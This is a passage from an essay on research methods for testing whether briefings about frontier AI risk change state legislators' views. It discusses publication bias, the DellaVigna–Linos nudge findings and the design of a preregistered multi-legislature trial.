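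There is also a case that old null results still hold, or even that they make the message look more effective than it would be now. Research on voter turnout suggests one reason. In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen dispute the common belief that the effectiveness of turnout tactics is "settled science", because researchers often test them in elections that attract little attention. A message that couldn't move legislators when AI attracted little attention has more competition now, and may also face a party line.

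Which of these forces is stronger probably depends on which objection kept the message from persuading legislators the first time. Later events may have convinced those who doubted that the danger was real, but they may have given those who distrusted regulation more reasons to say so.

### Positive results need the same scrutiny

Studies that find an effect can mislead in the opposite direction. Imagine that 100 teams each test the same warning on 129 legislators, and that its true effect is 0.1 standard deviations. About nine teams will get a significant result. To be significant in a study that small, an estimate has to be at least

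1.96 × 0.176 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations.

Even the smallest statistically significant estimate would be about three and a half times the true effect. If journals publish only the nine studies with significant estimates and not the other 91, readers will think the message is much more effective than it is.

Something similar seems to have happened with nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented, such as a better-worded reminder. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States. They compared these with trials in academic journals.

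| | Average gain in take-up | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in academic journals | 8.7 points | 33.4% |
| Trials by the government units | 1.4 points | 8.0% |

They estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. A working-paper version, *RCTs to Scale* (2020), mentions that some nudges reached people in person and others by letter, and suggests that institutional constraints account for such differences. For example, a government that has to reach a million people will usually send letters.

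Dividing every effect on legislators by six would be unjustified, because nudges aim at ordinary people's habits and Zelizer's briefings were neither letters nor nudges. But a campaign that copied his briefings would face similar constraints. A national campaign on frontier AI would need many briefers, some less skilled, and would lose most of the advantages he had as a bipartisan caucus's own intern. A cautious campaign would plan for an effect closer to 1.1 points, the bottom of his 95% interval, than to his average of 5.4.

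Null results can also be published selectively, because the surprising failure of a popular method is interesting enough to print. If every study were registered before it began, readers could count how many were never published.

### A study that would settle most of this

The most useful study would test one briefing in many legislatures at once, under a preregistered plan. Dunning, Bicalho and colleagues describe a model for this in *Meta-Analysis*, which covers a set of coordinated studies on whether information changes how people vote. Each study tested a shared intervention and alternatives of its own. An AI version could give all the legislators the same evidence about loss of control, while one state also tried a different messenger and another tried a briefing that opened with national security.

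In each legislature, researchers would randomly assign members to a meeting about frontier AI risk or an equally long and friendly meeting about something else, such as water pipes. Goodwill from the meeting alone then couldn't explain a difference between the two groups. Officemates should get the same subject because they tend to share what they hear.

Before the meetings, a separate survey team would ask members how likely they think a catastrophic loss of control is and how sure they are. The researchers could then define firm believers without knowing whose views had changed. If members' first answers predict their later ones with a correlation of 0.8, the first survey would also reduce the number of people needed to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations from 3,140 to about 1,130. The New Jersey team got answers from 55% of legislators after telephoning their offices. If half of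 the members answered both surveys, the study would need to cover about 2,260 members, or about 15 legislatures of average size.

Using 15 legislatures also lets the study detect smaller effects when drawing conclusions about legislatures outside it. If the true effect varies between legislatures with a standard deviation of 0.1, the minimum detectable effect for such conclusions would be about 0.12 with 15 legislatures, but about 0.19 if the same number of members came from only three.

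The researchers would ask members about their beliefs again after two weeks and after six months, and check what they remembered. They would also follow bills, votes and public statements for at least a full session. These records cover all members, including those who never answer a survey, so the researchers could check whether respondents' later behavior was unusual.

Researchers could easily collect predictions before a trial. DellaVigna and Linos report in their working paper on nudges that most forecasters overestimated the effects at scale, while people who ran nudges for a living were almost exactly right. Experienced advisers might be equally good at predicting the effect of a briefing. If so, campaigns could rely more on their judgement where no trial is possible.

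The main obstacle is labour. Somebody would have to meet about 150 members in each legislature, twice as many as Zelizer met, and campaign groups would have to choose whom they brief by lottery. But even a null result would be useful. If the briefing had no effect, a study of this size could usually rule out effects larger than about 0.13 standard deviations among all members, and about 0.25 among the fifth with the firmest beliefs. The study would not include members of Congress, so anyone who applied the result to them would have to argue that they resemble state legislators in whatever made the briefing work better in some states than in others.
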